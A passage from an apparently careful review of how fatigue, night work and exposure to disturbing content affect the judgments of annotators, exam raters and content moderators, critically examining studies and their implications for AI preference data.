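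Tests of hospital staff generally find poorer vigilance after night shifts. *Decreased psychomotor vigilance of female shift workers after working night shifts* (Behrens, Burek and colleagues, 2019) reported this in 74 women at a German hospital, most of them nurses. In *Comparison of Sleep and Attention Metrics Among Nurses Working Shifts* (2021), Di Muzio, Diella and colleagues tested 144 Italian nurses after morning, afternoon and night shifts. Typical reaction times were about 7% slower after a night shift than after a morning one. But the night shifts lasted 11 hours and the day shifts about six and a half, so the longer hours could explain some of the slowing.

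The nurses' lapses varied with where they worked. Nurses at three hospitals rotated from morning to afternoon to night shifts, while those at the other two rotated from afternoon to morning to night. The first group had about 1.8 lapses per test after a morning shift and 1.7 after a night shift, compared with 3.9 and 6.1 in the second group. These figures are converted from the logarithms reported in the paper. Di Muzio and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of the rota, but the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

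Jing, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem of unequal shifts in *The Association between Working Hours with Vigilance and Executive Function*. They tested 51 intensive care nurses in China, who worked the same 12-hour day and night shifts as the nurse in the example. The nurses took the test at the start of each shift and after 4, 8 and 12 hours. Lapses were more common after 8 and 12 hours than at the start or after 4 hours, and there was no significant difference between day and night shifts.

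This is some evidence that long hours matter in themselves, but weaker evidence that night work doesn't, because each test lasted only three minutes and contained about 30 signals. The nurses also had time off after each night shift, so they had little chance to build up a sleep debt over several nights.

### Sleep loss and complex judgment

Pressing a button when a counter appears is much simpler than reading a scan or comparing two essays, and simple tasks seem to suffer most from sleep loss. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* reports larger effects on alertness and sustained attention than on working memory, and making the memory task harder did not increase the harm. Dijk describes a similar pattern in a brain-imaging experiment, where sleep loss across the day and night altered activity in more than 40 brain areas during a simple attention task but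 in only one during a demanding memory task.

Sleep loss can also impair complex tasks. In *Sleep deprivation effects on basic cognitive processes*, people went without sleep for 24 hours, and their error rate on a test of holding back a wrong response rose from 6.2% to 12.5%. It returned to its starting level after one night's sleep. Their mental flexibility and the accuracy of their short-term memory did not change detectably. Holding back a first response matters in judgment work when the obvious answer is wrong, such as when the longer of two chatbot replies contains a mistake.

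A difficult task may hold a tired person's attention for the few minutes of a laboratory test, but not for a whole shift. According to the review *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, the impairment from sleep loss gets worse as time on task increases. If so, tests on rested people underestimate how quickly a night worker's performance declines.

Most of the evidence on clinicians concerns mental abilities rather than decisions about patients. *The effects of work on cognitive functions*, a systematic review, lists studies in which anaesthetists reacted more slowly and did worse at problem-solving after night shifts, and others that found poorer attention or memory in nurses and junior doctors. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* cites a more direct result, from a study of medical trainees in which diagnostic failures increased fivefold with a level of sleep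 deprivation common in hospitals. That increase is much larger than most effects of an ordinary working day, but the study concerned lost sleep, so it is weak evidence about well-rested people who work at night.

### University exams by hour

The body clock could also affect people who make judgments during the day, even though they work at more favourable hours. In *Timing matters! Academic assessment changes throughout the day* (2025), Vicario, Nitsche and colleagues looked for such an effect in 104,552 oral exams at an Italian university. The pass rate was 54.3% at 08:00, 72.4% at noon and 51.3% at 16:00.

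The records give the start time of each exam session, not the time each student was examined, so these hours are less informative than they look. About 79% of the exams were in sessions that started at 09:00, and a student in one of those sessions might have faced an examiner who had just begun or one who had been working for hours. The noon figure is based on 1,167 exams, about 1% of the total.

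Examiners who started at noon may also have taught different courses or marked more generously. Vicario and colleagues weighted the exams by course credits, but credits measure a course's workload, not how strict its examiner is. Their statistical tests treated every exam as independent, even though 680 examiners conducted all of them and one generous examiner could have passed dozens of students. Comparing each examiner's noon sessions with their sessions at other hours would remove much of this problem.

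Even if the midday peak is real, it might come from the students. Many young adults are at their best later in the day, so they may answer badly at 08:00. Vicario and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate students' performance from examiners' decisions. Their explanation of the examiners' behaviour could also fit opposite results, since they suggest that fatigue might make examiners less strict later in the day, but also that it might make them fail more students in the afternoon.

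### Annotators with clients in other time zones

During the Californian winter, an office day of 09:00 to 17:00 in San Francisco is 20:00 to 04:00 in Nairobi and 01:00 to 09:00 in Manila. An annotator working those hours would finish the fourth hour at midnight in Nairobi and at 05:00 in Manila. *The effects of work on cognitive functions* also lists impairments in shift workers at outsourcing companies, which gives some reason for concern about annotators too.

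But it isn't clear how many preference annotators work such hours, because documented schedules are hard to find. Annotators with foreign clients don't necessarily work at night, because a batch of chatbot replies, unlike a call to a call centre, can wait until morning. Night work is more likely if the client releases tasks during its own office hours, wants results the same day or expects annotators to join live meetings.

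Long hours and second jobs can cause tiredness even if the client is in the same city. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) describes Kenyan data workers organising against low pay, which may push people to work longer or take a second job. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes people with full-time jobs who also train AI systems outside their normal hours. If one of them starts annotating at 20:00 after a day in an office, the annotation log will record a new session, although the person may already have worked for eight hours and been awake for fourteen.

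These causes call for different remedies. Moving a shift to the daytime would help someone whose client sets night hours, but not someone who works 14 hours a day, and it might be impossible for someone with another job. To tell the cases apart, an employer or researcher would need to know when annotators last slept and what other work they had done, as well as when they logged in. Worker-led research could collect this information. In Data Workers' Inquiry, for example, data workers in countries including Kenya, Venezuela and Brazil study conditions in their own workplaces.

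### Online raters by starting time

One study, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), compares annotators who started at different hours. In it, 346 people recruited through the site Prolific each rated 50 real images and 50 that software had altered to fool an image-recognition system. The scale ran from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and the average rating was 0.87 for real images and −1.26 for modified ones. If tired raters were worse at telling the images apart, these two averages should have been closer together for people who started at hours when they were likely to be tired.

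Fazlija and colleagues sorted the raters into five groups by local starting time, and the averages were mostly similar across the groups. They varied more in one of the six experiments, which used the modified images that people found hardest to spot. That experiment had only 50 raters, an average of ten per group, so the variation could easily be chance. But a small loss of judgment would be most likely to show on difficult images. The researchers suggest fixing participants' working hours in future studies.

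The "late night" group is a poor test of the body clock's effect because it ran from 21:00 to 04:59. The body clock's drive to stay awake is near its peak at 22:00 and near its lowest point at 04:00, so combining people who started at those times could hide a large difference. The task also took only about 20 minutes, so the study provides no evidence about the fourth hour of a night shift.

The raters also chose when to work. Those who started at 02:00 may have been people who habitually stay up late and had slept until noon, and people who felt too sleepy could go to bed instead. The researchers excluded 25 people who failed attention checks, which could have removed some of the most tired raters. The steady ratings suggest that people who choose to work late can judge images about as well as people who choose to work in the morning, but annotators assigned a shift from 01:00 to 09:00 can't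 postpone their work when they are sleepy.

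## What annotation logs show about quality over time

Annotation platforms record who gave each label and when, so researchers can follow annotators for far longer than the 20-minute SCOOTER task. But most labels have no right answer to compare them with, and people who tire of the work can leave.

### Nine million annotations

The largest early record comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analysed about nine million image annotations that workers there produced over three to nine months. The workers wrote short descriptions of parts of an image, wrote questions and answers about an image, or checked whether those questions and answers were correct.

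The researchers had no answer key, so they counted a description or a question-and-answer pair as accurate if a majority of other workers judged it true. They counted a check as accurate if it matched the majority of three votes. This standard seems reasonable, since the researchers agreed with 98.2% of the majority decisions in a sample of 1,000. The table shows average accuracy at the beginning and end of people's time on a task. It covers only those who completed at least 100 tasks, each of which contained several items (50 for checks).

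| Task | People with at least 100 tasks | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 of 2,674 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 of 2,179 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 of 3,913 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Hata and colleagues concluded that long-term workers showed no significant fatigue. The averages changed very little, although individual workers' results rose or fell by about three percentage points. The change in descriptions looks larger when measured by error rate, which rose from 2.1% to 3.4%.

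This measure of accuracy also misses stock answers such as "The sky is blue," which workers can reuse because it is true of many photographs. Hata and colleagues found that people repeated themselves more over time. The share of two-word sequences that were unique fell from 82.4% to 78.4% in descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% in questions. Decision fatigue could explain this repetition, but so could self-interest, because the workers earned a fixed amount per task. People who checked answers sped up from 4.5 seconds per item to 3.4, probably through practice.

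### Workers who quit

One hundred tasks took five to seven hours. The table therefore leaves out about three quarters of the people who described images and about 95% of those who did the other two tasks. It doesn't include anyone who became careless after two hours and left.

In a separate experiment, Hata and colleagues found that many workers quit when their measured accuracy fell. They hired 1,134 people to check image descriptions and hid questions with known answers among the rest. One group of 267 could see their accuracy rating, based on the last 30 hidden questions, and risked having their work rejected if the rating fell below 96%. Of these, 200 stopped working once their rating dropped below that level. In another group the threshold was 70%, and almost everyone carried on even after falling below it.

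The people who quit weren't necessarily tired, or even getting worse. A threshold of 96% allows only one mistake in 30, so someone with a constant accuracy of 95% would fall below it about 45% of the time. Still, people whose recorded accuracy has fallen can drop out of a log.

When annotators leave partway through a session, later averages describe only the people who stayed, which creates *survivorship bias*. Suppose 100 people start labelling. Half are right 95% of the time throughout, while the other half fall from 91% to 85% over three hours. If everyone stays, average accuracy falls from 93% to 90%. If 40 of the 50 declining annotators leave before the third hour, the average ends slightly above 93%. A graph of accuracy by hour would show no decline, even though half the annotators got worse.

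Hata and colleagues partly avoided this problem by following the same people from start to finish. But the 100-task minimum still excluded anyone whose work got worse early and who left before reaching it. They also scaled each person's record to the same length, so the halfway point might be the 50th task for one worker and the 2,500th for another. If people tend to get worse after 20 hours, their declines would appear at different points on the curve and partly blur together.

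Hata and colleagues suggest that workers may also have taken a break or left when they felt tired. As with the English mammogram readers, the result may therefore not apply to people on assigned shifts.

### Declines that a long record can hide

Weekly averages can hide a decline within each sitting, even if they are measured perfectly for several weeks. Suppose a person's accuracy falls steadily from 94% to 83% every evening and recovers overnight. She would still average about 88.5% each week, much like the people who checked answers. Any such decline must have been smaller for the image descriptions. Their accuracy averaged about 97%, so a steady fall within each sitting could be at most about six points, from 100% to 94%.

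Hata and colleagues recommend using fewer hidden test questions for people who start well, because a person's accuracy on their first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth with an average error of 3.4 points. This would save money but also remove the data needed to detect a decline within a sitting.

### Falling agreement among three students

Annotation quality declined steeply in a much smaller project. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language they all spoke natively. They marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of 500.

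Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. This version of kappa corrects for the 20% agreement expected if people guessed among the five labels, so the scores mean that two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

Fatigue within a sitting is an unlikely explanation because the students spent little time labelling. By the sixth batch, the median gap between labels was under nine seconds, which makes 500 tweets about 75 minutes of work. The students took a month to finish the last batch.

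Two of the three students also gave longer runs of the same label as the weeks passed. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on "autopilot". But runs also get longer when a person uses one label more often. If the labels in the final dataset came in random order, the average run would be about 1.6. For someone who called 58% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 12% positive, it would be about 1.8, even if she read every tweet carefully. The longer runs could therefore also come from a student becoming stricter about what counts as negative.

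Speed did not predict agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was steady. Agreement fell most sharply after they had stopped speeding up, from 0.82 in the fourth batch to 0.64 in the fifth. They also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

The best predictor of agreement was the time between the three students' labels for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets they all labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 for the 2,148 they labelled more than a day apart. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the last, so the longer gap could account for nearly all of the fall in agreement.

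Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time are in a similar state and interpret borderline cases similarly. The students may instead have talked to each other. They couldn't see one another's labels, but three people who reached the same tweet within a minute may well have been in the same room. Near-perfect agreement is also surprising because the researchers consider the line between negative and neutral tweets ambiguous. If the students did confer, agreement in the early batches was artificially high, and the later figures are closer to what three independent readers would produce.

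The university calendar is another possible explanation. The sharpest fall coincided with the end of an academic quarter, when students had tests and deadlines, and the last batch overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. The students may have slept less, put in less effort or spread the work over more days. The later tweets could also have been harder to label. Tweet length made almost no difference to agreement, but irony can make even a short tweet hard to label.

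### Labelling within a single sitting

Most studies of single sittings are small, and few checked whether the labels were right. Annotators also learn quickly at the start. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), people got faster over roughly their first 25 tweets. The researchers used only the first 50 tweets from each person, partly because the data showed possible signs of fatigue. Comparing the first few minutes of a sitting with the last would mix the effects of learning and fatigue.

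In *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, Henley and Piorkowski (2024) state that annotators begin to show signs of fatigue after an hour, but they give no measure of fatigue, and nobody in their study labelled for a full hour. Ten employees of a technology company labelled chatbot conversations in two 25-minute tasks during a 75-minute session that also included training and questionnaires. Every participant completed more labels in the second task than in the first, which suggests that learning outweighed any fatigue.

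The story comparisons in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) are closer to preference annotation. Seven students each read 60 pairs of short stories by AI models and answered six questions about which story was better. The researchers logged the time spent on each pair and found that the students kept a steady pace. Four of the seven reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one said that fatigue would have changed the answers and two said "maybe".

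A steady pace is weak evidence of steady judgment, because someone who skimmed every story would also have a steady pace. The fastest student took a median of 108 seconds per pair, which means reading nearly 600 words a minute, before allowing any time for the questions. The researchers point out that this student was an experienced professional reader, and removing the student's answers barely changed the overall results. Agreement among the students was barely above chance, so it couldn't reveal much of a decline either. Each student had a week to do roughly two to seven hours of work, so they may never have worked long enough in one sitting to tire.

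Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, gives hourly figures for the decline in quality during preference labelling. Fifteen annotators, in three groups of five, compared pairs of AI replies. The first group picked the better reply, and the second used a five-point scale. The third used sliders to show how strongly they supported and opposed each reply, and the software counted the remainder as hesitation. Du reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour in the first group, 0.06 in the second and 0.03 in the third.

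These rates can't be used as estimates of fatigue, because Du doesn't define the "quality" that declined. The paper gives a formula for a quality score, but it depends on hesitation, which only the slider group could express. If quality runs from 0 to 1, a loss of 0.08 per hour would add up to 0.64 over an eight-hour day, which is hard to believe. Du also doesn't report session lengths or margins of error, and with five people in a group, one careless annotator could account for much of the difference.

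### Examination raters

Organisations that mark standardised tests have better data, because they can mix in answers that experts have already scored. In *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014) compared 72 raters who scored spoken answers from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The raters worked on four schedules, which differed in total hours per day and in how long raters worked before a break or change of task. They scored about 14,000 recordings, including 5,446 with known scores.

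On average, raters with shorter shifts or sessions were more productive, accurate and consistent. The most accurate and consistent raters worked six hours a day in three two-hour sessions.

This is the strongest evidence that long hours impair judgment in work resembling annotation, because the researchers compared different schedules and knew the right scores. But a difference between schedules doesn't show that judgment declined during the day, because raters who expect a long day may save their energy and score less accurately from the first hour. If each person worked only one schedule, each schedule had only about 18 raters on average. Accuracy was also high overall, so the differences may have had little effect on the final test results.

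*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) covers many more raters but measures time in days. At an American test-marking company, 1,329 raters scored schoolchildren's short written answers from 0 to 2. Experts had already scored some of the answers, and the raters couldn't tell which. Across 644,670 scores on these answers, the average error was about 0.16 points and did not change noticeably over the days that people worked.

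Raters on the evening shift had an average error 0.012 points larger than those on the day shift, equivalent to roughly one extra one-point error in every 80 answers. Longer hours can't explain the difference, because the evening shift lasted 3.75 hours and the day shift 6.5. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the body clock, because raters could choose a shift in another time zone. Someone in California, for example, could work an East Coast evening shift in the afternoon.

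Differences in difficulty among the answers accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy, while differences among raters accounted for 3%. A few hard answers near the end of a shift could therefore make an alert rater look tired. If the company kept the time of each score, its data could still show a small decline within shifts, because it would have roughly 100,000 checks for each hour of the day shift.

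Raters may also become more generous as they work. Mahshanian and Shahnazari (2020), in *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks*, asked four experienced teachers to mark 28 English essays in a three-hour sitting. The teachers gave higher scores to the last 12 essays they marked than to the first 16, and the highest scores to the last four. A run of better essays at the end can't easily explain this, because two of the teachers worked in reverse order. The teachers also wrote fewer comments as they went on.

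This pattern comes from only four teachers, so it may not be typical. The essays had no known scores, so the teachers could have been too strict at first rather than too lenient later. A teacher who has written the same comment on 15 essays also has a reason other than fatigue to leave it off the next one. Mahshanian and Shahnazari describe an earlier study in which three raters said they felt tired during four hours of marking on screen, but their scores showed no effect. A study of three people could easily miss a modest change, though.

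### Records that would separate the causes

A change in average quality could come from learning, dropout, item difficulty or fatigue. The table shows how a project could tell them apart.

| Cause | What it would look like | What the project needs to record or arrange |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | People improve, and stay better after a break | How many items each person has labelled in total |
| Dropout | The average changes because certain people leave | Every person's labels up to the moment they quit |
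| Item difficulty | Quality depends on the item, whenever people label it | A separate random order of items for each person |
| Fatigue | People get worse during a sitting and recover after a break | The time of every label and break, with hidden checks throughout each sitting |

Learning and fatigue both build up during a sitting, but a break should reverse only fatigue. An analyst can use this difference to estimate the two effects together:

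log-odds of a correct label = person + item + a × (total items labelled) + b × (minutes since last break)

Here "person" and "item" account for some people being more accurate and some items being easier. A positive *a* means people improve with practice, and a negative *b* means they get worse with time on task. This simple version assumes both effects build up at a steady rate, which is doubtful for learning. In *The influence of training and experience on rater performance* (2016), 20 teachers agreed more closely after training, but scoring up to 300 further spoken answers made little difference. Analysts can reduce the problem by leaving out each person's first few dozen items.

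Learning can also last for days. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE® General Test* reports on calibration, in which essay raters check their scoring against known scores before they start work. Among 46 experienced raters, the effect of calibrating on the first day lasted for at least three days of scoring. Because the improvement lasted over several nights, it is unlikely to be recovery from fatigue.

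Repeated items help check quality when there is no answer key. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) discusses a common practice in which raters rescore old exam answers. The answers haven't changed, so a consistent shift in scores must come from the raters or their instructions. A project that collects preferences could do the same with pairs of replies, as long as it swapped the replies' left and right positions the second time.

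*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) describes a small project that used several of these checks. Two annotators read 1,000 sentences from research papers and judged whether each use of the phrase "rather than" was annoying. Each annotator saw the sentences in a different random order, and 40 early sentences from each of the two batches reappeared later without warning. One annotator reported that tiredness and the ideas they had formed about the phrase changed which uses stood out. Repeated sentences can show that an annotator's judgment has changed, but to distinguish tiredness from a new opinion, some repeats would have to appear before a break and others after it.

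Dropout is harder to deal with, because people choose when to stop. Comparing each person's last labels with their earlier ones would show whether they got worse before quitting. A project could also assign session lengths at random, so that the people still working in the third hour aren't just those who feel alert.

Detecting a small decline in accuracy takes many checks, which are items with known answers. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 87% correct, a project would need about 1,800 checks early in people's sittings and another 1,800 late. If 5% of all items were checks, as at the test-marking company, the project would need about 72,000 labels in total, nearly seven times as many as the three Setswana annotators produced.

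## Repeated exposure to disturbing content

Some content moderators and safety raters spend much of their day looking at violence, abuse and hatred. Moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, and safety raters judge whether an AI system's outputs are harmful. A night's sleep may restore their alertness, but the effects of seeing such material for months could last much longer. This exposure might harm workers, change their decisions, or both. For example, a moderator who has nightmares may still apply the rules correctly. A moderator's decisions may also change without any distress, because threats that once seemed serious no longer provoke a reaction.

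### Moderators' mental health

Since 2013, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has accepted that repeatedly seeing details of traumatic events in films or pictures at work can lead to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *But Who Protects the Moderators?* (Dang, Riedl and Lease, 2018) mentions two moderators who sued their employer, Microsoft, alleging that the work had given them PTSD. Neither the manual nor the lawsuit shows how often such work leads to PTSD.

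Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, tried to measure this in two studies. (Microsoft paid for the research but had no role in its design or analysis.) The first was a survey of 166 moderators, recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material, and about two thirds had reviewed content showing physical or sexual abuse of children.

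The second study compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support and did not expect to see distressing content. Both groups completed the questionnaires from the first study, and trained interviewers assessed them for psychiatric disorders. In the table, "probable" means a questionnaire score above a standard clinical cut-off.

| | International moderators | US moderators | US comparison workers |
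|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Probable depression | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms, such as headaches | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | Not assessed | 5.3% | 0% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | Not assessed | 15.8% | 0% |

The paper also gives a PTSD rate of 47.8% for the international moderators, but that figure covers only the 90 who reported a traumatic event.

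The questionnaires probably overstate how many moderators are ill. Five of the 19 US moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off, but the interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 26%. Nearly a third of the comparison workers also scored above the depression cut-off. These scores are therefore misleading when compared with rates of diagnosable depression in the general population, which Gauthier and colleagues put at 2% to 10%.

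The interviewers found a current mood disorder in three moderators and none of the comparison workers. The paper reports a p-value of 0.04 for this difference, but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 0.07. It also reports that moderators were eight times as likely to have a mood disorder, although no ratio can be reliable when one group has no cases. Three months later, the groups' rates no longer differed detectably.

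The largest difference was in interviewer-rated PTSD severity, which was 1.5 standard deviations higher among moderators. Much of that gap comes from the method, because interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. They found such a trauma in all 19 moderators but in only one comparison worker, and the other 25 comparison workers apparently received scores of zero. The two groups' severity scores did not differ significantly on the questionnaire, which covered trauma of any kind.

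Eleven of the 19 moderators had had major depression at some point in their lives, compared with seven of the 26 comparison workers. Neither study assessed people before they started the job, so some of those episodes may have come earlier. Moderators who became seriously ill may also have left before they could take part, which would make the results understate the harm. These results are a good reason to worry about moderators' health, but they can't show how much of the illness the work caused.

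### Which moderators had worse symptoms

The number of hours a day that moderators spent on distressing content did not significantly predict PTSD or depression. This is only weak evidence that the amount of exposure doesn't matter, because most moderators spent no more than about four hours a day on such content. Among the international moderators who reported a trauma, each extra hour was associated with a PTSD score 0.64 points higher on an 80-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.64 to 1.91). At the upper end of that interval, four more hours would add over seven points. Two earlier surveys that Gauthier and colleagues describe did find more distress among moderators with more exposure.

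Frequent negative thoughts, such as seeing oneself as a failure, were the strongest predictor of symptoms. But seeing oneself as a failure is close to being a symptom of depression, so this result may be little help in identifying the cause. Negative thoughts also predicted symptoms three months later, though that analysis apparently didn't adjust for the symptoms people already had. Stress and avoidant coping, such as drinking or giving up on a problem, also predicted worse symptoms in several analyses.

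Moderators who thought their employer cared less about wellness had more symptoms of depression. Employers can influence that perception, but not a worker's temperament. However, depressed people may judge their workplace more harshly, and in the US study, moderators' views of their employer did not predict depression three months later.

People who review less extreme material can also become distressed. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) cites a report that people who labelled news articles had nightmares and felt overwhelmed by bad news. Gauthier and colleagues expect similar risks in AI red-teaming, in which people deliberately provoke an AI system into producing harmful outputs, but they did not study anyone who does that work.

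### Desensitisation, sensitisation and avoidance

Suppose a safety rater has spent six months reading graphic threats written by a chatbot. If she has become *desensitised*, a threat that would once have alarmed her now seems mild, so she passes more outputs. Her criterion for calling something harmful has become stricter, and both her hits and her false alarms fall. If she has become *sensitised*, the threats upset her more than they used to, and she flags more outputs, including some harmless ones. She may also *avoid* the material by skimming it, spending less time on each output and missing details such as a threat in the last line, which would lower her sensitivity (d′). Whether she passed or flagged more outputs would then depend on what she does when unsure. Any of these changes would be a rater state shift if it lasted.

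Some evidence supports each of these reactions, but it mostly concerns how moderators feel and work. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) reports that emotional desensitisation seems to develop naturally in moderators and helps them cope. It also describes moderators who shrink images, or who mute videos because sound makes the material much more upsetting. Muting protects the moderator, but it might hide a spoken threat and so could lead to mistakes.

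*Awe Versus Aww* (Cook, 2022) found something closer to sensitisation. More than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented social media posts, and those who had done the work for longer had a stronger negative experience. But the study compared different people at one point in time. If moderators who stop caring about the job tend to leave, those who stay will be more easily upset on average, even if no individual has become more sensitive.

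Moderators can become numb to disturbing content without labeling it differently. A rule such as "remove any video that shows a killing" applies the same way whether or not the moderator is shocked. Numbness should matter more when raters judge how disturbing or hateful something is, because their own reaction is part of the evidence.

Few studies have tested whether exposure changes the labels people assign. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) examined a related question in survey respondents rather than moderators. They rated online comments and then said whether they had witnessed toxic content or been its target. Compared with people without the experience, witnesses had 0.78 times the odds of rating a comment toxic, and targets had 1.48 times the odds. If half of the people without the experience would call a comment toxic, about 44% of witnesses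 and 60% of targets would.

The first result fits desensitisation and the second fits sensitisation, so the kind of exposure may matter as well as the amount. But people who see a lot of toxic content may differ from others in age or the websites they use. Participants also answered the questions about their past after rating the comments, so the comments could have affected their answers. People who readily call things toxic are probably also more likely to remember seeing toxic content, which could bias the data against the first result.

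A platform's ordinary records would not settle the question, because the kinds of items that reach moderators change. Mihalache and Szostak (2025), in *Wellbeing-Centered UX*, note that software increasingly handles the straightforward cases and leaves the ambiguous ones to people. A moderator who removes fewer posts this year than last may just be seeing milder posts. They also report that few studies have followed moderators over time.

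Giving moderators the same items at different times could reveal changes in their judgment, as it can with exam raters. Comparing them with a group that labelled harmless material for the same period would show how much of any change came from practice rather than exposure.

### Blurring images

If exposure is harmful, one solution is to show moderators less of each image. Das and colleagues tested this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who classified images as sexual, graphic or safe. Each person saw nine images in one of six designs. One design left the images unblurred. In the others, the blur was either fixed or could be adjusted by moving a slider, clicking to uncover an area permanently, or hovering the mouse over an area to uncover it briefly. The table shows how accuracy in each design compared with the unblurred one, and how many people agreed that they would feel emotionally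 drained by such work.

| Design | Accuracy compared with no blur (percentage points) | Would feel emotionally drained |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Fixed medium blur | −11.5 | 30% |
| Fixed strong blur | −26.9 | 19% |
| Strong blur with slider | −4.5 | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to uncover | −1.6 | 51% |
| Strong blur, hover to uncover | +0.4 | 18% |

The hover design protected people about as well as a strong fixed blur, with no detectable loss of accuracy or speed. Overall exhaustion scores were significantly lower with the hover design than with no blur. The click design didn't reduce exhaustion, perhaps because uncovering enough of each image took so many clicks.

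However, the participants had done the task for about 14 minutes when they predicted how a full-time job would feel. Their comfort and their balance of positive and negative feelings did not differ significantly between the designs. The researchers had also removed ambiguous images, so the accuracy result may not hold for borderline cases, where a small detail can decide the answer.

Tests of simpler filters have had mixed results. Das and colleagues describe a trial in which Google's own moderators were in a better mood when they saw images in greyscale, and still flagged the most violent images effectively. Blurring, however, irritated them. In a later randomised experiment with 309 mock moderators, neither fixed blurring nor greyscale reduced anxiety, bad moods or intrusive memories. Participants who saw blurred images said they put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which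 might explain why blurring didn't help.

*Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* reports that applying a cartoon filter to videos significantly reduced negative emotions, as did mixing in pleasant videos. Cook had tried a similar approach with moderators of text posts, showing them cute or awe-inspiring images, but the images had little effect.

### Softening hateful text

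Blurring doesn't work for text, because the harm comes from the meaning. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that covers the name of the group under attack and replaces offensive expressions with milder ones. Eighty people in South Korea, 11 of whom had moderated online communities, judged 100 news comments, half of them hateful. Of the four groups of 20, one saw the original comments, one saw them with the targets hidden, and one saw them with milder wording. The last group saw both changes but could click to reveal the original words.

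In the table, deleting a hateful comment counts as a hit. The false-alarm rates follow from the published hit rates and accuracy.

| Version | Average severity rating of hateful comments (1–5) | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Minutes for 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.94 | 79% | 62% | 4% | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 3.56 | 75% | 54% | 4% | 18.1 |
| Milder wording | 3.66 | 80% | 67% | 7% | 26.1 |
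| Both, with originals on request | 3.58 | 79% | 71% | 13% | 25.2 |

The tool did not measurably protect people's wellbeing. All four groups felt worse and more tired afterwards, with no significant difference between them. Even so, 75% of the people who saw milder wording believed it had protected them. Park and colleagues suggest that the extra time spent on each comment, or the effort of guessing the original words, may have cancelled out the benefit. The task was also short, and with 20 people per group the study was likely to detect only a large benefit.

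Accuracy and hit rates did not differ significantly either. The paper notes that people who could reveal the original words had a higher hit rate, and suggests that the tool encouraged more careful judgment. But their false-alarm rate was also higher. Calculated from the average rates, their d′ was about 1.7, compared with 2.1 for people who saw the original comments, and their criterion (c) was 0.3, compared with 0.7. If the difference is real, they were more willing to delete comments but no better at recognising hate.

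However, all three groups using the tool rated the hateful comments as significantly less severe, even when they could look up the original words. The tool may therefore be acceptable for deciding whether to keep or delete a comment but unsuitable for collecting severity scores. An AI system trained on those scores would learn to rate hateful comments as milder than readers of the originals do.

Some of the people who saw the original comments worried that the hate speech was affecting their own opinions. One began to wonder whether the baseball players under attack had really done something wrong. People who used the tool said it helped them keep their distance from the opinions in the comments. If that effect is real, it could protect judgment over months of work, but Park and colleagues did not measure desensitisation or sensitisation.

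### Protection without better labels

Preventing harm to workers is a good enough reason to adopt a protective measure, even if it doesn't improve their labels. Factories fit guards to machines to protect people's hands, whether or not the guards improve the product. The hover design is therefore worth offering to image moderators, because it reduced expected exhaustion with no measured loss of accuracy or speed. Neither its benefits over months of work nor any harm from it has been proven.

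The case for softening text is weaker. Milder wording made the work about 40% slower without a measured benefit, and moderators with a fixed quota would have to work longer or rush unless their employer lowered it. Mihalache and Szostak argue that all such tools should be optional, because a tool that gets in the way of the work is itself frustrating.

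## How tired judgments would affect preference data

Preference annotators often have no right answer to aim for, whereas content moderators have written rules to apply. Few studies have followed preference annotators long enough to see whether they tire, so most of the evidence has to come from other jobs.

### What carries over from other jobs

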